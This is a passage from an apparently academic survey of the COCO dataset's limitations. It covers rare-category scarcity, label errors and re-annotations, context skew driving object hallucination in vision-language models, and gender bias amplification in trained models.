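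Rare categories are also hard to learn because a few examples can't show the full variety of an object. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, separated this effect of scarcity from that of imbalance, though this was not their purpose. They trained Mask R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, on random subsets of COCO. With 1,000 images instead of 118,000, its AP fell from 36.4 to 9.8, even though 89% of the categories still had more than 20 instances. A random subset keeps roughly the same proportions between categories, so most of the fall must come from having fewer examples.

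### Rare objects in LVIS

Gupta and colleagues relabelled COCO's photographs with a much longer list of categories. Annotators took turns adding one object of a new category to each image, until three of them had found nothing to add. The team kept a category for an image only if two separate rounds had produced it. The resulting dataset, LVIS (Large Vocabulary Instance Segmentation), has 1,203 categories, according to *MosaicFusion* (2023). Of these, 337 are rare (found in at most 10 training images), 461 are common (11 to 100 images) and 405 are frequent (more than 100). Labelling more photographs doesn't remove the rare group, because new rare objects keep turning up.

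LVIS also handles unlabelled objects differently from COCO. For each category, annotators aimed to label every instance in one group of images and confirmed that the object was absent from another group. LVIS scores a detector's boxes for that category only in those two groups, so detecting an object in an image that wasn't checked for it doesn't count as a false positive.

Gupta and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN on an early version of LVIS and tried several ways of choosing the training images. The scores below are AP for outlines, averaged over five training runs.

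| Choice of training images | All | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 21.0 | 3.2 | 21.3 | 27.7 |
| Mild repetition of rare categories | 23.2 | 13.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Stronger repetition | 21.8 | 9.8 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
| Class-aware sampling (all categories drawn equally often) | 18.7 | 8.5 | 19.0 | 22.3 |

Without resampling, the detector scored 27.7 on frequent categories and almost failed on rare ones. LVIS's rare categories are far scarcer than any in COCO, where even the category with 198 instances would probably count as frequent. The first row therefore shows the effect of extreme scarcity, and a detector trained on COCO should do better on toasters.

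With the usual COCO settings, which discard boxes scoring below 0.05 and keep at most 100 per image, the detector had an AP of 0.6 for rare categories and 11.0 for common ones. When the team kept boxes with any score, up to 300 per image, AP rose to 3.2 for rare categories and 21.3 for common ones, but only from 25.2 to 27.7 for frequent ones. The detector had been finding many of the less frequent objects but scoring them too low to be kept. Anyone who uses a ready-made detector with its default threshold may lose rare objects in the same way, and the only drawback of lowering the threshold is more false alarms to sort through.

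### Resampling and reweighting

Repeat factor sampling, the method used in the second and third rows of the table, shows the detector some images more often than others. If a fraction f of the training images contains a category, and f is below a chosen threshold t, the method repeats those images √(t/f) times on average. In the second row, t is 0.001, or 57 of the 57,000 training images, so a category that appears in 10 images has a repeat factor of √5.7, or about 2.4. An image with several categories gets the largest of their factors.

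This mild repetition quadrupled AP for rare categories and lowered it by 0.6 points for frequent ones. Raising t to 0.01 reduced AP for frequent categories by 2.1 points and also gave a worse result for rare ones, probably because the detector memorised the few pictures it was shown repeatedly. Repetition also can't fully balance the categories, because most photographs show several things. Repeating a photograph of a toaster also repeats the people in the same kitchen.

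Reweighting changes how much each example contributes to the loss without changing the choice of images. For instance, it can reduce the penalties that objects of other categories impose on a rare category's score. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Equalization Loss for Large Vocabulary Instance Segmentation*, combined a loss designed for rare categories with extra data from other detection datasets. Compared with a plain Mask R-CNN, AP rose by 11.4 points for rare categories and 5.1 overall, and the system won that year's LVIS challenge. The gain for rare categories is close to the 10.2 points from mild repetition, but part of it may be due to the extra data.

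Another kind of reweighting deals with the imbalance between objects and background. Detectors often train on about three background regions for each object, because using all the background would teach them to predict "nothing here" too readily. In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) describe how focal loss avoids this by giving less weight to examples the detector already gets right with confidence. RetinaNet, which uses focal loss and trains on all the background, drew boxes around empty background less often than most of the detectors they compared, and missed slightly fewer objects than Mask R-CNN.

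Both remedies change how much existing examples count in training. *MosaicFusion*, a later approach, creates extra training images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. These images can add variety that repeating existing ones can't, but they can only show an object as the generator has learned to draw it.

### What a single score hides

Each of the 80 categories has a 1.25% weight in COCO's score, so nine toasters count as much as 11,004 people. If a detector has an AP of 50 in every category and a change in its training makes it miss every toaster, its overall AP falls only to 49.4. Someone who reads only the overall AP would not know that the detector can no longer find toasters.

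A failure on a subgroup of people is even harder to see. Suppose every box the detector draws is correct, so that its AP for "person" equals the percentage of people it finds. It finds only 60% of the people in a group that makes up 8% of the total, and 90% of everyone else. Annotators labelled about that share of the people in COCO as darker-skinned. AP for "person" is then 0.92 × 90 + 0.08 × 60 = 87.6, instead of 90. Overall AP is an average over 80 categories, so this loss of 2.4 points lowers it by 0.03. That is less than the variation between training runs of the same detector, which had a standard deviation of 0.17 points in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

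Publishing AP for each category would reveal failures on the toasters but not on the subgroup, which shares the label "person" with everyone else. Scores for the rarest categories are also imprecise. If a detector finds six of the nine toasters, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 88%. The LVIS challenge returns only overall AP, partly because Gupta and colleagues consider scores unstable for categories with so few test examples. Averaging over many categories makes the score stable enough to rank detectors, but it also hides failures that a user may care about.

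### Objects that nobody labelled

Some of COCO's missing labels are deliberate and fall in the crowd regions of dense scenes, which the scoring ignores. Missing labels outside these regions do more harm. If a carrot is unlabelled, the detector learns to treat it as background during training, and a correct box around it counts as a mistake during testing. Tests for object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that is not in the image, can also count correct answers as mistakes if they rely on COCO's labels.

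Bolya and colleagues looked at Mask R-CNN's most confident mistakes on COCO. Bad annotations accounted for 50 of 100 cases in which the model had apparently boxed background and 30 of 100 in which it had apparently put the box in the wrong place. Other cases were ambiguous because they depended on questions such as whether a mannequin is a person or whether a reflection counts as the object it shows.

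Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of outlines and found several recurring faults. The drawing tool couldn't erase, so the holes in scissor handles are filled in. Some outlines of dining tables include the dishes on top, while others exclude them. One outline sometimes covers a whole bunch of bananas. They also found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in the validation set, often with different labels for the same object, such as "chair" and "couch" for an armchair.

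COCO-ReM is a corrected set of labels for MS-COCO. Its creators used SAM (Segment Anything Model) to redraw the object outlines, and added objects from LVIS and from detectors trained on it. They checked every redrawn outline in the validation set by hand, but not those in the much larger training set. The number of labelled instances rose from 36,781 to 40,689 in the validation set and from 860,001 to 1,093,027 in the training set.

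All fifty detectors the team tested scored higher on the new labels. For four of the best, average AP rose from 49.6 to 57.3 when only the outlines changed, then fell to 55.6 when the team added objects from LVIS. The rough outlines had therefore made the detectors look much less accurate than they were, while the missing objects had made the test slightly too easy. The ranking of the detectors also changed, mostly in favour of a family of models that draw sharper outlines. SAM's style of drawing may have helped those models, although the manual check limits how far its outlines could have strayed from the real edges.

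In 11 categories, including scissors and dining tables, the same four detectors scored lower on the corrected labels. They had learned the faults in the original labels, and often filled in the handles of scissors or included the dishes in the table. A model trained on COCO-ReM performed about as well as one three times its size trained on the original labels.

### The 2026 re-annotation

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the COCO validation set from scratch, along with images from the detection datasets PASCAL VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes. For every category, three annotators in turn marked each possible instance with a point. Others drew boxes around the points, and at least 11 people voted on what each box contained. Missing objects were the most common error in all four datasets, while wrong categories were rare.

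Relabelling increased the number of labelled objects in COCO by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Labelled people increased from 11,004 to 16,667, books from 1,161 to 3,218 and carrots from 371 to 2,039, while hair driers fell from 11 to 7. The imbalance is therefore greater than it appeared from the original labels, with about 2,400 people for each hair drier.

The 40% figure overstates how often COCO's annotators overlooked objects. Many of the added objects lie in crowd regions, which the original annotators painted over on purpose, and many others are tiny. Penquitt and colleagues count 16,219 missing boxes, but only 2,685 when they require objects to be at least 40 pixels high and 80% of votes to agree on the category. In a separate check of 600 images, experts concluded that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new labels missed 6.1%. At that rate, completing the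 original labels would add about 15%, not 40%. The experts counted 7.8 objects per image, while the new labels contain 10.3, so the experts probably counted fewer of the objects in dense scenes.

The new labels have faults too. They lack 3,057 of the original boxes, two-thirds of which the team judged valid on review. Annotators also saw a suggested category before they voted, which made them more likely to choose it. For kitchen objects, this raised the suggested category's share of the votes by 17 percentage points, which a statistical correction reduced to 7.

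The team tested six detectors on both sets of labels. The scores are AP for boxes.

| Detector | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| YOLOv8-World | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 |

Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable. The best and worst detectors keep their places, but RT-DETR-L loses its 0.7-point lead over YOLOv8-L, and Faster R-CNN loses its 2.6-point lead over YOLOv8-World. A gap of two or three points on COCO is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

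Scores rose on COCO-ReM but fell on Penquitt and colleagues' corrected labels. The two results are compatible because Singh and colleagues scored outlines, which their COCO-ReM corrections made much more precise, whereas Penquitt and colleagues scored boxes and mainly added objects that are hard to find. Grounding DINO's AP for small objects fell from 40.1 to 28.0, while its AP for large objects hardly changed (72.6 and 72.9).

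### When label errors matter in a small study

Exploratory research looks for patterns or tests whether a method is feasible. Missing carrot labels make no difference to a test of whether a program can process COCO's images at all, and they matter little in a study of large objects. They also matter little in a study of only which categories appear in an image, because one labelled carrot is enough to mark the image as containing carrots. Lin and colleagues estimate that their eight workers per image caught over 99% of the categories present.

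Counts are much less reliable. In the original labels, bananas are the most common food in the validation set, just ahead of carrots, but the new labels include nearly three times as many carrots as bananas. Comparisons between types of scene are also risky, because the errors are concentrated in crowded ones. A student who compares the number of people in street markets and living rooms will underestimate the difference, because many people in the markets are labelled as part of a crowd region instead of individually. A larger sample won't help, because the labels undercount people in markets throughout the dataset.

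Researchers who depend on one category can check its labels themselves. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators took 2.5 seconds on average to look through a COCO image for one category and mark what they found. At that speed, one person could check all 5,000 validation images for toasters in about three and a half hours.

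## Context skew and the errors it causes

Context skew means an object appears mostly with certain other objects, people or settings, so a model can learn to identify the object by its surroundings. In COCO's 2014 training images, skis appear with a person in 2,180 photographs and without one in 29. A model can do well on such data by learning what skiers look like, but it may then miss a pair of skis leaning against a wall.

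Using context is often sensible. If a blurred shape on a desk fits a computer mouse and a bar of soap equally well, and mice outnumber bars of soap on desks by 50 to 1, the shape is almost certainly a mouse. But if the photograph is sharp, and its details are 1,000 times more likely for soap than for a mouse, the odds favor soap by 20 to 1, even on a desk. Relying on context does harm when the setting outweighs clear evidence like this in a model's prediction, or when the model learned the 50 to 1 odds from a dataset and someone uses it where the odds are different.

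COCO's makers probably strengthened the skew when they searched Flickr for pairs of objects and had workers discard iconic pictures, many of which show one object alone. Imagine that Flickr holds 700 photographs of skateboards with a rider and 300 of skateboards alone. If searching and filtering keep half of the photographs with a rider and a tenth of those without, the dataset gets 350 and 30, and the share with a rider rises from 70% to 92%. The size of this effect is hard to isolate, because people mostly photograph skateboards in use anyway. Searching for each object paired with many others may also have found it in more settings.

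### Scoring the dependence on context

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, measured how far a classifier depends on context. They used COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that adds labels for backgrounds such as roads and ceilings, and trained a network to score each image for each of 171 categories. Their bias score for an object and a possible context is

bias = (mean score for the object in images with the context) ÷ (mean score for the object in images without it).

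The object is present in all of these images, so a classifier that ignored context would get a bias score near 1. Suppose a classifier scores three photographs of a snowboard with a person at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for "snowboard", and two photographs of a snowboard alone at 0.3 and 0.1. The means are 0.8 and 0.2, and dividing the first by the second gives a bias score of 4. The score doesn't measure the reverse, which is whether the classifier needs a snowboard to recognise a person.

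For each object, Singh and colleagues chose the highest-scoring context that appears in at least 20% of the object's images. They then kept the 20 objects with the highest scores. For nine of these objects, mostly sports equipment, the context is a person. The other pairs include keyboards with mice, buses with roads and hair driers with towels.

The table shows eight of the pairs. Average precision (AP) here measures how well the classifier ranks whole images that contain the object above images that don't.

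| Object and context | Bias score | Training images with context | Training images without | AP with context | AP without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball glove, person | 339.15 | 1,834 | 19 | 91.0 | 12.3 |
| Skateboard, person | 7.36 | 2,473 | 38 | 91.3 | 14.8 |
| Tennis racket, person | 4.15 | 2,336 | 24 | 97.6 | 53.5 |
| Snowboard, person | 2.86 | 1,146 | 22 | 73.0 | 2.1 |
| Skis, person | 2.28 | 2,180 | 29 | 91.5 | 2.8 |
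| Microwave, oven | 2.08 | 632 | 450 | 60.9 | 35.3 |
| Car, road | 1.94 | 5,794 | 2,806 | 79.7 | 36.7 |
| Cup, dining table | 1.76 | 3,186 | 3,140 | 68.1 | 33.0 |

The highest bias scores are very imprecise. A ratio becomes enormous when its denominator is close to zero, and the team calculated the scores on a fifth of the training images, which would contain only about four baseball gloves without a person. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and got a score of 31 for baseball gloves instead of 339, and 1.26 for tennis rackets instead of 4.15. Still, 18 of the 20 objects on their list matched the original list, sometimes with different contexts.

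Over all 20 objects, AP averaged 66.2 with the usual context and 24.5 without it. That gap overstates the effect of context, because AP falls when there are fewer images to find. The test set has 984 images of skis with a person and 9 without, and Singh and colleagues ranked each group against the same 39,511 images that contain no skis. A classifier that ignored people entirely, recognised two-thirds of the skis in either group and wrongly flagged 30 of the images without skis would find 656 of the images with a person, and 96% of the images it flagged would be correct. For skis without a person, it would find 6 images, and 17% of those it flagged would be correct.

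Cups are a better guide because the test set has similar numbers of cup images with a dining table (1,449) and without one (1,514). AP still falls by about half, from 68.1 with a table to 33.0 without. Some of this fall may occur because the cups are smaller or darker when there is no table. Singh and colleagues report that poor light and small objects were common reasons for failure, and that skateboards photographed alone appear from more varied angles. The context effect is probably real and large, but these scores don't measure its exact size.

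### Two remedies

The first remedy uses class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributed to a category's score. When skis and a person appear together, training penalises the classifier if the map for "skis" overlaps the map for "person". A second penalty keeps both maps close to those of the original classifier, because training could otherwise reduce the overlap by shifting the maps off the objects.

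The second remedy is feature splitting. The network summarises each image as 2,048 numbers before it scores the categories, and this method divides those numbers into two halves. If a training photograph shows an object without its usual context, the method trains only the first half on it and replaces the second with an average from recent images. It trains both halves on all other photographs. The first half should therefore come to represent the object, and the second its surroundings.

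Feature splitting also gives the rare photographs more weight in training. The weight is the square root of the ratio of images with the context to images without it, with a minimum of 3. For skis this is √(2,180/29), or about 8.7.

The next table shows mean AP for the 20 objects under both remedies and two simpler ones: giving the rare photographs ten times the usual weight, and deleting every training image in which one of the objects appears with its context.

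| Method | Original, without context | Original, with context | Replication, without context | Replication, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Separating the maps | 26.4 | 64.9 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 | 28.1 | 64.8 |
| Tenfold weight | 30.4 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| Deleting images | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 59.6 |

Kim and colleagues confirmed that both remedies help with objects out of context and that feature splitting barely reduces performance when the context is present. However, they had to make the first method's second penalty ten times as strong as in the original to reach 26.9, since the published setting gave only 24.6. Feature splitting without the extra weight scored 23.6, slightly worse than the ordinary classifier, and the extra weight without feature splitting scored 24.0, so the method needs both.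 Deleting images did far less damage than Singh and colleagues had reported.

In the original results, three of the 20 objects account for about three-quarters of the average gain from feature splitting. The score for skis rose from 2.8 to 27.0, for skateboards from 14.8 to 34.4 and for baseball gloves from 12.3 to 34.0. These three scores are based on just 42 test images without a person. Seven objects got worse, including cups, which fell from 33.0 to 27.4.

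Results are more encouraging on UnRel, a separate collection of photographs of objects in strange situations, such as a cat on a skateboard. For the three of the 20 objects that appear in UnRel, feature splitting raised AP from 42.0 to 52.1 in the original study and from 43.0 to 49.9 in the replication, with no further training.

### Objects that are not there

Context can also cause object hallucination, an error in which a model's output includes an object that is absent from the image. This is now a standard concern with vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Developers finish training these models on instruction sets, which contain example requests and answers about images. In 2023, many of these sets used COCO photographs.

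Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five such models to describe 2,000 COCO images. When they requested "a brief description", 62.7% of the captions from LLaVA mentioned at least one of COCO's 80 objects that was not in the picture. To find out whether the models tended to invent common objects, the team used a hit ratio:

HR@k = (1/n) × Σ (hallucinated objects in image i that are among the top k) ÷ (all hallucinated objects in image i).

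The sum runs over n images. The top k objects are either those that appear most often in COCO or those that most often appear with a given object, such as a dining table. Suppose a model wrongly reports a chair, a cup and a hair drier in one image and a person in another, and all but the hair drier are in the top ten. The two images score 2/3 and 1, so HR@10 is the average, 0.83.

For the four models in this analysis, 42% to 55% of hallucinated objects were among the ten most common objects in COCO. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. The range was 52% to 59% for chairs and 60% to 76% for cars.

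If the models had picked absent objects at random from the 80 categories, only about one in eight would have been in any given top ten. But the two hit ratios overlap, because people and chairs are common both throughout COCO and around tables. A model that just mentioned frequent objects would also score well on the dining-table version.

### POPE's three sets of questions

Li and colleagues designed a test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), that helps to separate frequency from co-occurrence. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO images. Each image gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The questions about present objects are always the same, but there are three ways of choosing the absent ones:

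- Random: any objects that are not in the image.
- Popular: the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset but absent from this image.
- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often occur with the objects in the image.

POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model finds). A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 67. LLaVA scored between 67 and 69 because it answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of context.

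For more balanced models, the most informative figure is how often they output "yes" for an absent object, which we can calculate from the published results. The table includes three newer models, which Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested on corrected labels in *RePOPE*.

| Model | Labels | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Original | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| InstructBLIP | Original | 16% | 31% | 45% |
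| InternVL2.5-26B | Corrected | 7% | 14% | 21% |
| Ovis2-4B | Corrected | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Corrected | 2% | 4% | 6% |

Every model in the table makes more mistakes about popular objects than about random ones, and the most about objects that usually accompany what is in the picture (the adversarial questions). The increase from popular to adversarial questions is the best evidence in POPE that co-occurrence matters in addition to frequency. The newer models make far fewer mistakes, but their error rates still roughly triple between the random and adversarial questions.

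### When the labels are corrected

Missing labels could produce the same pattern, because objects that belong in a scene are the most likely to be present but unlabelled. Neuhaus and Hein therefore had two people relabel POPE's 500 images by consensus. The object was in fact present for 0.3% of the random questions about supposedly absent objects, 2.6% of the popular ones and 2.2% of the adversarial ones. Another 1.3%, 4.4% and 7.3% were ambiguous, for instance because an airport vehicle may or may not count as a car. These errors are too few to explain why InstructBLIP's rate rises from 16% to 45%, and the pattern persists for the newer models after the corrections.

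The questions about supposedly present objects had more faults, with 9.3% wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. COCO's workers had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Such errors reward a model that outputs "yes" too readily, because that answer is marked correct even when the image contains no broccoli.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and retested 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B, which had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, fell from first place to tenth by average F1. InternVL2.5-78B, which had answered "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. Corrected labels had changed the ranking of object detectors much less. One reason for the large shifts is that the models' original F1 scores were close, between 85.7 and 90.1, so small corrections could move a model many places. A lead of one or two points on the original POPE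 is therefore poor evidence that a model hallucinates less.

### Newer models and unusual scenes

By 2025, leading models answered nearly all of POPE's easier questions correctly. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, changed which object each of 50 POPE questions asked about, but kept the images and correct answers. For an image of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat, both of which were present. For an image of a field with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, both of which were absent. GPT-5's F1 score, averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, fell from 100 to 61. The score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, fell from 98 to 58. Fifty questions are too few for precise figures, but a fall of about 40 points is much larger than chance would produce.

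ORIC then presents a larger test of 2,000 questions about COCO images. GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6. GPT-5 missed 29% of the objects that were present but unexpected, but wrongly reported only 11% of those that were absent but expected. In one example, it missed a train in an office.

The team selected these questions to be hard, so the scores are a poor estimate of how often the models fail on ordinary photographs. To find unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a scene and kept the smaller ones that it rated as unlikely to be there. Small objects are harder to see in any setting, but size does not explain the whole difference between the two tests, since GPT-5 found 94% of large objects in POPE and 84% in the new test. Faulty labels are also an unlikely explanation, because Qwen3-VL-8B's score hardly changed when people relabelled 200 of the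 questions.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looked for misleading cues automatically. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranked the images by how clearly each cue was visible. The paper compared the 100 COCO images where a cue was strongest with the 100 where it was weakest, separately for images with and without the object. The hallucination test excluded three categories, including dining tables, because COCO's labels miss them too often.

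| Model | Finds the object, cue present | Finds the object, cue absent | Hallucinates it, cue present | Hallucinates it, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest of these models and has the smallest differences on COCO, but it still finds objects less often when the cues that usually accompany them are absent and hallucinates them more often when those cues are present. All the differences are somewhat inflated, because Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest effect for each object, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. They found that the effects exceeded those of a random baseline, but they warn against using them to rank models. Asking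 the models to ignore misleading backgrounds, or even naming the strongest cue in the question, did not remove the problem.

### Is COCO the cause?

Singh and colleagues directly tested how context skew affects image classifiers. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on COCO, keeping the number of COCO training images for each of 20 objects fixed while changing the fraction that showed the object without its usual context. As that fraction rose, all the classifiers they tested got better at recognising the objects out of context. Because the number of images stayed the same, the improvement came from what the images showed.

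The evidence that COCO causes these errors is weaker for vision-language models. Li and colleagues found that hallucinations follow COCO's frequencies, but chairs also accompany tables in most homes, photograph collections and writing about dining rooms. A model could learn to expect a chair from any of these. They describe the models' instruction sets as mostly based on COCO, but they did not compare models trained with and without COCO's images.

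Some hallucinations also follow from the words that a model has already written. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, examined captions of the same 2,000 images. In 20% of LLaVA's hallucinations and 16% of those from another model, mPLUG-Owl, the invented object was the one that appears most often in COCO with an object mentioned earlier in the caption. For example, writing "table" may lead a model to add "chair" whatever the image shows. This effect overlaps with the effect of the image, because the object mentioned earlier was often present.

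Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) found in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that captions with hallucinations have higher co-occurrence scores. The score adds up the links between pairs of objects in a caption, so it tends to rise with the number of objects mentioned. They also found that hallucinations cluster towards the end of captions and among words the model was unsure of. Long captions may therefore have both more hallucinations and higher scores, even if neither causes the other.

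Hosseini and colleagues separated the influence of the image from that of the language more directly. They removed the parts of COCO images that showed an object and asked Qwen2-VL whether the object was there. It answered "yes" for 35% of images with a strong cue and 15% of images with a weak one, so the remaining scenery influenced the answer. It also answered "yes" for 5.5% of completely black images, which had no scenery to influence it. On another dataset, the team trained simple classifiers on the output of an image encoder, without a language model. These classifiers also found objects less often, by about 6 points, when the usual cues were missing.

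The problem therefore starts at least partly in how models process images, and language adds to it. But none of these tests identifies which training images produced the models' learned associations. The same effects appear with photographs from ImageNet, which suggests that COCO is at most one source among several. A controlled test would train two identical models on instructions that differ only in how often objects appear together.

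ORIC trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on 600 questions about unexpected and missing objects in COCO's training images. The model's score on the ORIC test rose from 79.6 to 82.8, and the rate at which it reported absent objects fell from 15% to 10%. The share of unexpected objects it found barely changed, rising from 75% to 76%. Better-chosen examples can evidently reduce the errors, though this doesn't prove that COCO's original co-occurrences caused them.

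The source of these learned associations matters less to someone who uses such a model to explore a collection of photographs. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 pictures with a dining table contain a chair, as do 100 of 1,000 pictures without a table. Chairs are six times as common in the pictures with tables. Among those pictures, the model detects a chair in 95% of the ones that have one and 20% of the ones that don't, for a total of 650. Among the pictures without tables, it detects a chair in 80% of the ones that have one and 1% of the ones that don't, for a total of 89. The researcher would conclude that chairs are 7.3 times as common in pictures with tables, and a larger collection would not correct the error. The same distortion can arise when the context is a person's apparent gender.

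## How trained models amplify gender associations

A model trained on photographs in which most cooks are women may label an even larger share of cooks as women. This effect, called bias amplification, occurs when a model's predictions link two things, here a gender and an activity, more strongly than its training data do. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) proposed a measure of it that later studies adopted, and found amplification in a model trained on COCO. They are a different team from the one that labelled gender and skin tone in COCO in 2021. Anyone who uses a trained model to count who does what in a collection of photographs will get counts that exaggerate the skew the model learned.

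### The bias score

For an object or activity o and a gender g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)],

where c(o, g) is the number of images that show o with a person of gender g. A score above 0.5 counts as a bias towards that gender. To measure amplification, researchers calculate the score once from the training labels and once from the model's predictions on new images, then subtract the first from the second.

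The cooking example comes from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled by activity. Women appear in 66% of its cooking images, so the training score is 0.66. On new images, the model identified the cook as a woman in 84% of cooking scenes, so the predicted score is 0.84 and the amplification is 0.18. The ratio of women to men in cooking images therefore rises from about 2 to 1 in the training data to more than 5 to 1 in the predictions.

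Mean amplification averages this difference over all the objects:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ [predicted b(o, g) − training b(o, g)].

The sum includes each object once, paired with the gender it appears with more often in training, and |O| is the number of objects. The calculation assumes that the new images resemble the training images. If the new set contained more women cooking than the training set, the measure would show amplification even for a perfect model.

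COCO has no gender labels, so Zhao and colleagues inferred gender from the captions. This method rarely confuses men with women, but it assigns a gender to many images where gender is unclear. They kept only the 66 object categories that appear often enough with people. Their model predicted one gender and a set of objects for each image, with a separate score for each gender-object pair. It could therefore learn to associate "snowboard" with "man", so that either label made the other more likely.

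In the training data, 86.6% of the objects were biased towards men, including snowboards, boats and tennis rackets, and the average score was 0.65. Knives, forks and spoons were biased towards women. On new images, mean amplification was 0.036, and about two-thirds of the objects showed amplification. The mean was 0.081 for objects with a training score above 0.7. Bias towards men increased by more than 0.1 for both keyboards and computer mice.

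The average effect is modest. An object that appears with men in 65 of 100 training images would appear with men in about 69 of 100 predictions. The paper's summary table gives the average as 0.032 instead of 0.036 for the same set of images, and as 0.040 for a second set, so the third decimal place means little.

### Why a model exaggerates

A model can amplify gender associations even when it makes good use of its evidence. Suppose 66 of 100 cooking photographs show women, and the cook is clearly visible in half of the photographs and hidden in the other half. The model correctly labels the 50 visible cooks as 33 women and 17 men. For the 50 hidden cooks, it can use only the setting, so "woman" is always the better guess. It therefore labels all 50 as women, for a total of 83 women out of 100, almost the figure for imSitu.

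Always guessing "woman" is right for 66% of the hidden cooks. Guessing "woman" at random 66% of the time would reproduce the true ratio, but would be right for only 0.66² + 0.34², or about 55%, of them. Training for accuracy therefore encourages a model to exaggerate the ratio whenever it has to name a gender. Most real pictures contain some evidence of gender, but it is weak. A hint of short hair might outweigh a 55% majority of women but not an 80% majority, which may be why the strongly skewed objects showed more amplification.

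### Holding predictions to the training ratio

Zhao and colleagues reduced amplification without retraining the model. They added a corpus-level constraint, which applies to the predictions for a set of images as a whole. For each object or activity, the predicted gender ratio had to stay within 0.05 of the training ratio. In the cooking example, women could make up at most 71% of the predicted cooks.

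The method enforces this through repeated small corrections. If the model labels W cooks as women and M as men, W − 0.71 × (W + M) must be zero or less. With 84 women and 16 men, the excess is 13. The method multiplies this by a step size of 0.1 and shifts the scores for every cooking image by 1.3 in favour of "man". Because the scores are logarithms of probabilities, the label changes to "man" wherever the model had rated "woman" more likely by odds of less than about 3.7 to 1. The method then recounts and adjusts the shift, for up to 100 rounds.

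On COCO's test images, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.021, a cut of 47.5%. The number of objects outside the permitted margin fell from 38 to 16, and average precision barely changed, from 45.40 to 45.38. The method has little effect on accuracy because it mostly relabels images for which the model gave the alternatives nearly equal scores. It did not always reach its target, and in the cooking example the share of women fell only from 84% to 80%.

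The constraint needs all the test images at once, so it can't help a program that describes one photograph at a time. It also assumes that the test images have the same gender ratios as the training images. Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) raise both objections in *Women Also Snowboard*. The constraint also uses the training ratio as its target, so if COCO shows too few women on snowboards, a model that satisfies the constraint perfectly will still show too few.

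### The base-rate problem

The bias score treats 0.5 as neutral, although men outnumber women in COCO. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which also took gender labels from the captions, reports that 69.2% of the labelled images show men. An object unrelated to gender would therefore score about 0.69 towards men and be counted as biased.

In COCO, the objects that lean towards men have an average score of 0.65, below the share of men in the dataset. About half of all objects score between 0.5 and 0.7. The measure counts these as biased towards men, even though most of them appear with women at least as often as expected from the overall share of women.

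The error can reverse the sign of amplification. Suppose 690 of 1,000 images show men and 310 show women. Of the 100 images that contain a knife, 60 show men and 40 show women. If knives were unrelated to gender, we would expect 69 men and 31 women, so knives are associated with women. Now suppose a model labels the people in the knife images as 50 men and 50 women. The model has strengthened the association between knives and women, but because the score towards men has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, the measure records a reduction in bias.

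Later measures of amplification correct for this by comparing each pair with the number expected by chance. Directional measures also separate two kinds of mistake that mean amplification combines:

- Gender predicted from the object. Among the images that really contain a knife, the model in the example labels 50% of the people as women, when the true share is 40%. The amplification is 10 points.
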